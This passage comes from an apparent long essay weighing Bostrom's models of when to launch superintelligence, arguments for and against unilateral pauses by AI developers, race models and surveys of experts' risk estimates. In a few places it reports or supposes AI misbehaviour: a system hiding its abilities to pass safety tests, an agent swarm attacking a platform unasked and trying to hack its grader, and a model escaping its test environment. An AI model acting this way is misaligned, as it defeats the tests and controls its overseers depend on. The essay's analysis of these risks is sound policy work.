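| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
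| None (basic model) | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay | 14.3 years |
| Later years count less (3% discount a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay | 27.1 years |
| Moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting means giving less weight to a benefit the later it comes. At 3 percent a year, a year of life 50 years from now counts for less than a quarter of a year today. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 present years, and the 40 years a person would ordinarily have left are worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never model falls from 97 to 44 percent. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. But his own table lists delays of 29 and 76 years at 3 percent, which he calls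 a medium rate, when safety progress is slow.

The better life would be after launch, the shorter the best wait, but only up to a point. Even an infinitely good life would not justify launching regardless of the risk, because a failed launch would forfeit it. With 3 percent discounting and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, launching immediately is never best if the risk is above about 34 percent, however good life would be afterward. Discounting otherwise favors a longer wait, because impatient people care less about living for centuries. But when the improvement is large, discounting can favor a shorter wait, because impatient people also dislike waiting for the good years to begin.

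Bostrom then considers that ten more years may matter less to someone who already expects to live another 1,390 years than to someone who expects 30. He gives a life of x years a value proportional to x^(1−γ), where a larger γ means more aversion to risk, and uses γ = 0.26, a typical value in health economics. Doubling a person's remaining life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so she would refuse a coin flip between doubling it and dying. But without discounting, a life 35 times as long is still worth about 14 times as much, and the highest acceptable risk falls only from 97 to 93 percent.

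A modest delay can still end in a very dangerous launch unless safety research is fast. Under all the assumptions in the table, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 21 percent, whether it started at 50 or 99. That is about ten times the 2 percent that Aaronson said he might accept. If the risk falls by half each year, the best time is when it reaches about 4 percent.

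### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom then divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build an AGI system (artificial general intelligence, which he does not separate sharply from superintelligence), and researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, a developer has one but has not yet deployed it widely, so researchers can examine it and use its abilities in their own work. He therefore expects a "safety windfall" in the first months of the second phase, followed by slower and slower progress.

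In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then at 25 percent for a year, at 5 or 10 percent for five years, and at 2 percent after that. The risk falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years. If the system already exists and the rate in the five-year stage is 5 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more.

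Each of those pauses ends exactly when one of the assumed stages ends. The advice to pause for months or a few years therefore depends largely on the guess that fast progress will last about that long. The guess is reasonable, since people usually solve the easier problems first. But nobody has yet been able to study a superintelligence, and if fast progress lasted five years, the best pause could be much longer.

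Bostrom also considers hurrying through the first phase. Suppose AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year until AGI arrives. The best plan would be to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, which would leave a risk of about 10.5 percent at launch. If developers instead took the full five years, the best pause would be 3.6 months, and the risk at launch would be about 8.2 percent. Hurrying would bring the launch forward by four years and add a little over two percentage points of risk.

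He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On these numbers, the decision is close. Four years of deaths at today's rate come to about 250 million people, while the added risk amounts to about 180 million expected deaths. The calculation also leaves out any harm from hurrying itself. If developers who skipped years of preparation learned less from their first months with the system, the advantage of hurrying could easily disappear.

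A plan to develop AI quickly and then slow down also requires enough time to slow down. Companies only a few months ahead of their rivals could not pause for 1.3 years without losing their lead, unless the rivals paused too. Bostrom expects short pauses to be possible in some such cases, for example if American and Chinese projects both agreed to suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centers were idle. He also lists many ways a real pause could backfire, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

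### Safety tests

A developer would not know the true risk in advance, so Bostrom also models a series of tests. The developer considers starting risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent equally likely. Each time research lowers the risk by another fifth, the developer tests the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The tests can usually distinguish an 80 percent risk from a 10 percent risk, but they can't reliably distinguish 10 percent from 20 percent.

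The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. Tests can lengthen or shorten the average wait. If a system already exists and progress later slows to 5 percent a year, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If progress slows only to 10 percent a year, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk at launch slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, which people accept because they get the benefits sooner.

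In this model, the most dangerous systems are the most likely to fail a test. But Häggström worries that a clever system could recognize a test and hide its abilities. If so, some of the most dangerous systems might pass most easily, and a developer who followed the rule would launch them early.

### Who can afford to wait

People's interests differ because some will die much sooner than others. Someone in their late eighties has roughly a 10 percent chance of dying within a year. Under the timing rule, if the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, they would gain from launching as soon as it was below about 48 percent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone. For her, waiting another year is worthwhile whenever it makes the launch any safer, though this will change as she ages.

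Bostrom adds that people whose lives are hard have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. On a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, the interests of the old, sick and poor would therefore favor an earlier launch. People in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich countries, but they still have fewer years left on average because their lifespans are shorter. He gives no numbers for how much sooner a prioritarian should launch.

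Whether giving extra weight to the worse off favors an earlier or later launch depends on who counts as worse off. If people with few years left do, the old get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. The launch should come later if a person has had a full life by about 70 and gains little from living longer. Young people would then have the most to lose, since a failed launch could take the decades that their grandparents have already enjoyed. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it. He thinks people find extra years in old age unattractive mainly because of illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might remove.

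As evidence that old people value their lives, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is a good answer to the full cup view, but it counts against his claim that people in poor health have less to lose. These patients valued a year in their present state at least as much as eleven months of excellent health. They had little to gain from better health alone, so their case for an early launch would have to depend on living longer.

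Better medicine would also let people wait longer. Bostrom estimates that if treatments developed without superintelligence slowed aging by 90 percent, waiting 50 years would harm people less than waiting 10 does now. If a system with a 50 percent risk already exists, lowering the death rate before launch to 1 in 1,400 a year lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the best pause becomes about 15 years. But Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, and he assumes in his main results that they will not arrive. A reader who expects them within a few decades should favor a longer wait than those results suggest.

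### The restriction to existing people

All of these models take a person-affecting view, which judges an outcome by its effects on people who exist now or will exist in any case. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may never exist. Bostrom states the person-affecting restriction in the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and again before the first model. He planned to analyze the impersonal view as well, but he set that work aside and warned that it might never get done.

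The restriction makes a big difference. Heart disease kills the patient in the surgery comparison, and old age will likewise kill everyone now alive. But old age doesn't kill humanity, because people have children, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence would cause human extinction. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction, as he argued in 2003.

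A much weaker concern for the future also changes the results. Suppose people cared about humanity's survival, apart from their own, as much as they cared about living to 1,400. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait would increase from eight months to about seven years.

A reader of the version Bostrom posted online objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality. The now-or-never formula does imply that any generation with an average of 40 years left should accept a 96 percent chance of extinction for a 4 percent chance of living 1,400 years. If people had taken such a gamble in 1900, almost certainly nobody alive today would exist. A strict defender of the person-affecting view could answer that this would have wronged no one now alive, since people who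 never exist cannot miss anything. Many readers will take that answer as a reason to reject the view.

Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be one part of a more complicated ethics. He compared it to a caucus in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views share the decision. If so, the paper gives the conclusion of only one of those views. That conclusion matters, since most people care a great deal about whether they and their parents will die of cancer, but it cannot decide the question alone.

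### What people want

Häggström objects that the models deal with people's well-being and mostly leave out their preferences. He doubts that an average person would accept a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years if they survived. He expects the person would find the question absurd. A supporter of the models could reply that people are confused about what they want, but Häggström calls that paternalism. He can accept some kinds of paternalism, but not the kind that offers radical life extension along with a 95 percent chance of killing everyone.

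Bostrom partly answers this objection. People's stated preferences may reflect different beliefs about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards, and people sometimes misjudge their own interests. A quick refusal also doesn't show what someone would choose after careful thought. But his allowance for risk aversion may be too small. With the risk-aversion parameter γ at 0.26, a person with 40 years left should accept a coin flip between immediate death and 102 more years of life, which many people would surely refuse. The estimates of γ come from research on ordinary human lifespans, so they are weak evidence about how people value a life of 1,400 years.

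A person's aversion to risk can limit how much risk the argument justifies, however large the benefit. Someone who would refuse a one-in-ten chance of immediate death for *any* number of extra years would accept only a risk below 10 percent from superintelligence, even if it could make her live forever. A more detailed model of safety progress will not settle whether her refusal is reasonable, because that is a question about values.

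People also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom's reader mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom answered that concern for children favors waiting but concern for elderly parents favors hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world, and he left the wish for the world not to end to the analysis he had postponed.

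The cancellation applies only to people who are already alive. A woman who hopes for grandchildren has a reason to wait for a safer launch, and grandchildren who don't exist yet have no offsetting wish for her to hurry. Häggström says his own case is similar, because he cares about future generations and the models leave that concern out. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. A heart patient normally decides for herself whether to have surgery. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that his analysis could inform the choice, whoever ought to make it.

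### Headlines and assumptions

Some critics think the paper's headline claims hide the assumptions behind them. Bostrom opens the abstract by saying that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery, and in the conclusion he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy". He doesn't add in either place that this holds only if future generations don't count. He states his assumptions clearly in the body of the paper, with formulas and many alternative values, but a reader who remembers only the comparison will remember a much broader claim than the models support.

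Häggström calls the passage about existing people a "deniability clause". He imagines Bostrom answering critics by saying that reckless conclusions are merely what one ethical view implies, while those conclusions influence policy. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the impersonal one for a future that may never come. He particularly fears that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, will take the published analysis as encouragement to go faster.

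Bostrom agreed that people might well quote the paper in this careless way, and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message". He introduced the online version with a warning against fixating on the specific numbers, and added that there were other important factors to consider. On his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, whereas the other online version has "becomes plausible".

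Anyone who cares only about existing people and expects superintelligence to add even a few years to their lives will find it hard to avoid concluding that building it now is better than never building it. That conclusion holds at most published estimates of the risk. The case for building it soon is much weaker, because it depends on how fast safety improves, how many people die in the meantime and how much people discount the future. A realistic death rate alone can lengthen the best wait from eight months to about ten years.

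## The view that stopping alone does not remove the risk

A developer that refuses to build superintelligence is still exposed to what its competitors build, just as Bostrom's heart patient still has her disease if she refuses the operation. So people who think building superintelligence is a bad gamble can still conclude that a careful developer should keep going.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei has run Anthropic on roughly this reasoning since its founding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic tried to build carefully, succeed commercially and push its competitors to compete on safety as well.

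By September 2026 Amodei had decided that this was not enough. Since about that summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building its successors, and he feared that progress would outrun anyone's ability to control it. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the software that graded them. They did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet.

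He proposes slowing AI development without halting it. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

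Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step makes promises easier to check but doesn't itself gain any time, and the steps that could gain a year or two depend on other people. At the end of November, Anthropic did put off the main training of its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter period he had hoped for in September. In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.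 He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### When stopping lowers the risk

Suppose a developer's system would carry a risk p of catastrophe. If the developer stops, a rival builds a system instead with probability r, and the rival's system carries a risk q. The total risk is p if the developer builds and rq if it stops, so stopping lowers the risk only if rq is less than p.

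If the risk is 10 percent when the developer builds (p) and 20 percent when a rival builds (q), whether stopping reduces the risk depends on how likely the rival is to build after the developer stops (r). If that chance is 80 percent, stopping leaves a risk of 0.8 × 20, or 16 percent, which is 6 percentage points higher than if the developer had built. If it is only 30 percent, stopping leaves a risk of 6 percent, which is 4 points lower. The two choices are equally dangerous when r is p/q, which is 50 percent here.

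The result depends as much on q as on r. If the rival is as careful as the developer, stopping lowers the risk unless the rival is certain to build, in which case it makes no difference. So a company that uses this argument has to show that it is safer than whoever would take its place, and companies are poor judges of that. Suppose two companies each estimate their own risk at 10 percent and the other's at 20, when both are actually 15. If each expects the other to build with 80 percent probability, each will calculate that stopping would raise the risk from 10 to 16 percent, when it would actually lower it from 15 to 12.

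The argument also has little force for people who think any superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. With p and q both at 95 percent, stopping reduces the risk to 76 percent even if the rival has an 80 percent chance of building. The argument is most persuasive to someone who thinks careful developers face a moderate risk and careless ones a much larger one.

q can include Amodei's concern about authoritarian states. Suppose the rival's system carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and a further 30 percent chance of a lasting dictatorship, which the developer regards as half as bad. The rival's launch is then as bad as a 35 percent risk of catastrophe, and a 30 percent chance that the rival launches is worse than a 10 percent risk from building. But someone who adds dictatorship to q should also add to p the risk that the company or government that wins the race at home abuses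 its power.

### When both build, or when rivals respond

The formula assumes that one successful launch ends the race, perhaps because the winner's AI can prevent dangerous projects elsewhere. Without that assumption, a developer who builds adds a risk without removing the rival's. If the rival has an 80 percent chance of building regardless of what the developer does, stopping leaves a 16 percent risk, while going ahead raises the total to about 24 percent (10 percent plus 16 percent of the remaining 90). With these numbers, building is safer only if the developer's launch cuts the rival's chance of building from 80 percent to below a third. A company therefore needs both a good safety record and some account of how its AI would stop other people from building theirs.

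Additional rivals strengthen the case for building if a successful launch ends the race. With two rivals who each have a 30 percent chance of building, the chance that at least one builds is 51 percent. Stopping then leaves a risk of 10.2 percent, slightly more than the 10 percent from building. With three such rivals, stopping leaves a risk of about 13 percent.

The chance that rivals build may also depend on how a developer stops. If a company quietly cancelled a project, its rivals might carry on as before. If it stopped in public, let in inspectors and offered to stay stopped as long as others did, it might reduce r from 80 to 40 percent, which would lower the remaining risk to 8 percent. Stopping could also make rivals more dangerous. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies can afford costly precautions only if they have a lead and some market power. He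 expects that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.

Recent events give some evidence that companies influence each other. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Less than a month later, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the Saturday Amodei's essay appeared, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The speed is striking because these companies rarely agree on anything. But they may have been reacting to the same frightening incident rather than to each other, and endorsing a slower pace is much easier than delaying a training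 run.

Chinese companies might respond differently. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes an argument by the blogger Scott Alexander that the United States has about ten times China's computing power and that China is pursuing a "fast follow" strategy. A company that mostly follows will have less to copy if the leader stops, so its own system may arrive later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. If the leader halted, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. Safety researchers could use that year to study existing models. If the rival adopted their published methods and this cut its risk from 20 to 11 percent, stopping would leave a risk of 8.8 percent, even with an 80 percent chance that the rival went on to build.

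### Safety in a race

So far q has been fixed, but a rival chooses how careful to be, and its choice depends on how close the race is. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of this choice. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

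A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader's AI is safe with probability s and the enmity between teams is e, a follower who accepts defeat gets s × (1 − e). To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under s − D, which is also roughly what winning would be worth to it. It has no reason to do this if s − D is no more than s × (1 − e), which means s is no more than D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D is at least e, and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. It falls to 50 percent if enmity is 0.4, and to zero if enmity is 0.2 or below.

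Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut safety just enough to beat them.

The effect of stopping depends on who stops. In a race between three teams with skills of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the leader quits, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead, and the chance rises to 80 percent. If the team in second place quits instead, the leader is 0.4 ahead, and the chance falls to 20 percent. *pause from behind losing heroically* uses a simpler race between two teams and similarly advises a team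 that wants to survive to pause when it is behind. This is awkward for companies that justify staying in the race on safety grounds, since it implies that any of them in second place should drop out.

The result for leaders assumes that the others ignore the leader's example and that the first AI determines the whole outcome. Gan mentions two newer racing models from 2026, one by Fudenberg and Koh and one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which the rival also makes strategic choices.

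Gan's own model leaves out the rival but treats its arrival as a deadline, so development can finish at most a year late. The regulator also limits the risk each month. The proposed plan is to do safety research first and then follow the usual development path behind schedule. Computing power quadruples in a year in the model, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to repeat the usual path, instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity of safety research for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Both figures build on the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they are better evidence of how valuable a year could be than of how dangerous AI is. Few companies can delay development by a year, though a government might be able to.

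### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026 Alexander published *Against SURA*, which started a long argument among people who take the danger from AI seriously. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, under which companies that care about safety must stop regardless of what their rivals do, and employees who care about it must quit, even if they work on safety. Under the definition, countries that care about safety must also ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to continue.

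Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts it will happen. Plan C is a fallback in which the companies that care most about safety build up a lead, pause among themselves when AI is about to become really dangerous, and use the time gained to make one system safe. They would release it just before less careful companies catch up. If the safety-focused companies stop now, or lose their safety researchers, Plan C becomes much harder. Alexander thinks a large share of the futures in which people survive depend on Plan C.

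Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, calls this Alexander's best point and agrees that people should prepare for Plan A to fail. But he thinks the burden of proof falls on those who keep building something that might kill everyone. He also argues that resignations attract attention and help the case for a global pause, and he tentatively expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C. In the calculation, Alexander treats the chance that rivals will build as mostly fixed, while Mowshowitz thinks people who stop can reduce it.

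Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects that a company can stop without promising to stay stopped. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading developer halt its work on more capable AI and resume if others don't follow. During the pause, its researchers would move to safety and products. The company could start with a definition of the pause that suits its own teams, which is easier than negotiating one with everyone else, and tighten that definition as others joined.

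Suppose the developer loses part of its lead during a conditional pause, so that its own risk rises from 10 to 12 percent if the rival doesn't follow and it has to resume. With an 80 percent chance of that happening, the total risk is 0.8 × 12, or 9.6 percent, which is slightly lower than the 10 percent from building straight away and much lower than the 16 percent from stopping for good. The pause is safer than building straight away as long as the developer's risk after resuming is below 12.5 percent. The calculation also assumes that a rival who follows actually stops, and Irving admits that this would be hard for a company to judge. If a competitor announced a pause but kept buying chips, managers would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether to resume, which he says companies are not used to doing.

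The AI Futures Project recommends a similar course for the United States. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that the Americans are serious. The United States would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and even then as slowly as it could without losing.

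Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a more basic objection to Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) compares it to openly nationalist calls for America to win the race. The tone is very different, but in both plans, people who believe they are the good ones hurry to build a dangerous technology before the bad ones do. Nearly everyone in a conflict believes they are on the good side, so Buterin thinks people should follow rules that would still work well if their opponents followed them too. Plan C fails that test because if every company followed it, they would all be racing each other.

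Alexander answered with his own analogies, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander says that war is evil, but nobody should ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally. He also says that a world without nuclear weapons would be better, but no country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. Pace replies with a story about Mexico in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest its members too.

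The two sets of analogies concern different decisions. Alexander asks what one side should do when nobody can restrain the other, whereas the government in Pace's analogy can restrain both. Someone could consistently want Ukraine to keep fighting and the Mexican government to arrest everyone on both sides. The Ukraine analogy also leaves out an important risk, because the Ukrainian army is unlikely to wipe out the people it defends. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, but a country can keep them for decades as a deterrent without launching them. An AI system may escape its developer's control during training or testing, before anyone has decided to use it.

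### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom thinks a pause could do harm in other ways besides leading to permanent bans and a shift to military work. It might come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Governments might write poor regulations, and companies might spend their effort on formal compliance instead of reducing risk. Work might move underground, to less scrupulous developers or to less cooperative countries.

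Different kinds of pause carry different dangers. Work moves elsewhere when a pause has gaps, while a ban can become permanent only if it has very few gaps. *ai pause will likely backfire*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the complaint that a halt by one company or country favors "the least responsible actors". This is a good reason to want other companies and countries to join, but a weak objection to a pause that includes them.

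The worry about pausing too early was stronger a few years ago. Amodei says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more useful to study.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, doubts that a halt would last forever. She compares people who worry that it would to a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people are unlikely to forget about it. But they may still be unable to restart it if a treaty lets some governments block it.

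A pause on training could also let chips accumulate, so that developers make one sudden jump when it ends. Sudden progress is harder to learn from than gradual progress. In Gan's model, the same growth in computing power could help, because developers would need a smaller share of their computing power for capability research and could use more of it for safety. The outcome depends on whether anything limits developers after the pause.

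### "Someone else will do it"

In this calculation, only the total risk matters. Many people think it also matters who causes a disaster, and philosophers debated the excuse that "someone else will do it" long before anyone applied it to AI.

In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who can have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes this work, but an older colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. This is very close to Plan C, with r at 100 percent and q larger than p. A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this was wrong because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. He argued that a theory that gives George's actions the same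 importance as his replacement's leaves no room for George's integrity.

Williams didn't think refusing was always right. In his other example, a traveller named Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, but that this was less obvious than utilitarians believe. Jim can see exactly whom he will save, whereas George can only guess how much worse his replacement would be. An AI developer is in much the same position as George.

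Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He cared mainly about consequences, so he accepted that an act that really makes no difference may not be wrong. But he warned that people overlook the side effects of taking part, such as the example they set, and very small harms that add up. In his story, a hundred bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the thefts leave every villager without lunch.

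Glover's point about small harms applies well to employees. If a thousand engineers shared equally in causing a 10 percent risk of extinction, each would add a hundredth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that is 800,000 expected deaths per engineer. An engineer can fairly answer that the company would hire a replacement. The effect of resigning then depends on how good the replacement would be and whether anyone would notice the resignation.

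The excuse is much weaker for a company that has helped to create the race. If five companies each continue because the other four will, each may be right about the others, but the danger exists only because all five reason this way. A company that says it would prefer everyone to stop should at least publicly offer to stop if the others do, and accept inspections that would make the offer believable. Amodei's first step goes some way towards this, although he offers only to slow down, not to stop.

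### One developer and all states

People often use the argument against stopping alone to oppose agreements to stop together, where it hardly applies. In Alexander's March 2026 dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes that America and China both slow the training of new AI. The opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. The supporter is happy to discuss whether China would refuse or cheat, but the opponent never raises either possibility.

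Under a treaty among all states, r is the chance that someone builds superintelligence in secret. Suppose r is 5 percent, and that carelessness would give a secret project a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is then 2.5 percent, far below the 10 percent from building openly. The chance of successful cheating would have to exceed 20 percent for the treaty to be riskier than building openly.

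An agreement among democracies falls between these cases. Amodei's second step would reduce the pressure among American companies but leave China outside. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, argues that countries need a wider verification system and proposes a United Nations process to create one. Lifland also thinks a domestic slowdown is too little, because making the risk very small would probably take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

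Better evidence about how rivals respond to a pause would settle part of the disagreement. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small test. If competitors begin their next large training runs on schedule, that suggests a short pause by one company doesn't slow the others. If they also wait, without a technical reason, the chance that rivals respond is higher than Alexander's argument requires. Six weeks may be too short to show either result, because training runs are often delayed for ordinary reasons. A longer conditional pause like the one Irving proposes would be more informative.

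Researchers would also need to find out what inspectors can verify. A big computing center is difficult to hide because of its size and power use, so finding one is easier than confirming what its chips are doing. In Gan's comparison of possible rules, an inspector enforcing a complete halt to research would have to confirm that no computing power trains or improves models. If the rule lets companies continue safety research, the inspector must also distinguish that research from work on more capable AI, and the same experiment can serve both purposes.

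Evaluators embedded in several companies could compare how careful each one is. That comparison might matter even more than knowing whether rivals would stop. If the evaluators found that a company was no safer than its competitors, that company could no longer claim that stopping would make the world more dangerous by leaving the work to them.

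## The view that expert estimates are not crash rates

Any calculation about whether to build superintelligence or stop needs a probability of disaster, and people who distrust the plane and roulette comparisons often begin by asking where that probability comes from. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so any figure for the chance that it causes a catastrophe is a personal judgment, unlike a revolver's odds or an airline's crash rate. Two well-informed people can give figures that differ by a factor of a hundred without either making an arithmetic mistake. On this view, people who hear the plane comparison expect a measured risk but are given a guess.

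### Where "half the engineers" came from

AI Impacts, a research group, ran the survey behind the plane comparison in the summer of 2022. It contacted about 4,271 machine learning researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences the year before, and 738 of them (17 percent) responded, some only in part. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the wording of the questions. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

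The median answer for that outcome was 5 percent, but 48 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent, so "half the engineers" is a fair summary. The plane story leaves out the 25 percent who gave that outcome no chance. It also leaves out the good outcomes, though respondents on average gave 14 percent to "extremely bad" and 24 percent to "extremely good".

Two other questions in the survey asked directly about extinction, and each went to a random subset of respondents. One asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, and the median was 5 percent. The other asked about the same outcome resulting from a human failure to control AI, and the median was 10 percent, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap may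 be due to chance, or respondents may have found the more detailed story more plausible. A writer who used the broader question could have said that half the engineers put the risk at 5 percent or less.

Aircraft engineers normally estimate a crash rate by testing parts of a finished design. AI Impacts asked its survey respondents for their "current best guesses" and told them the whole survey would take about 15 minutes.

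### Later surveys and individual estimates

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers from six publication venues, and 2,778 (15 percent) took part. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that this time 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. The drop from 48 percent may partly reflect the wider pool of researchers. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists the results only as "coming soon".

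Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, addresses in the FAQ the suspicion that worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. People who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else. This is good evidence against a biased sample, but the matching median is less reassuring about the estimate itself, because people who haven't thought about the subject may be answering largely by reflex.

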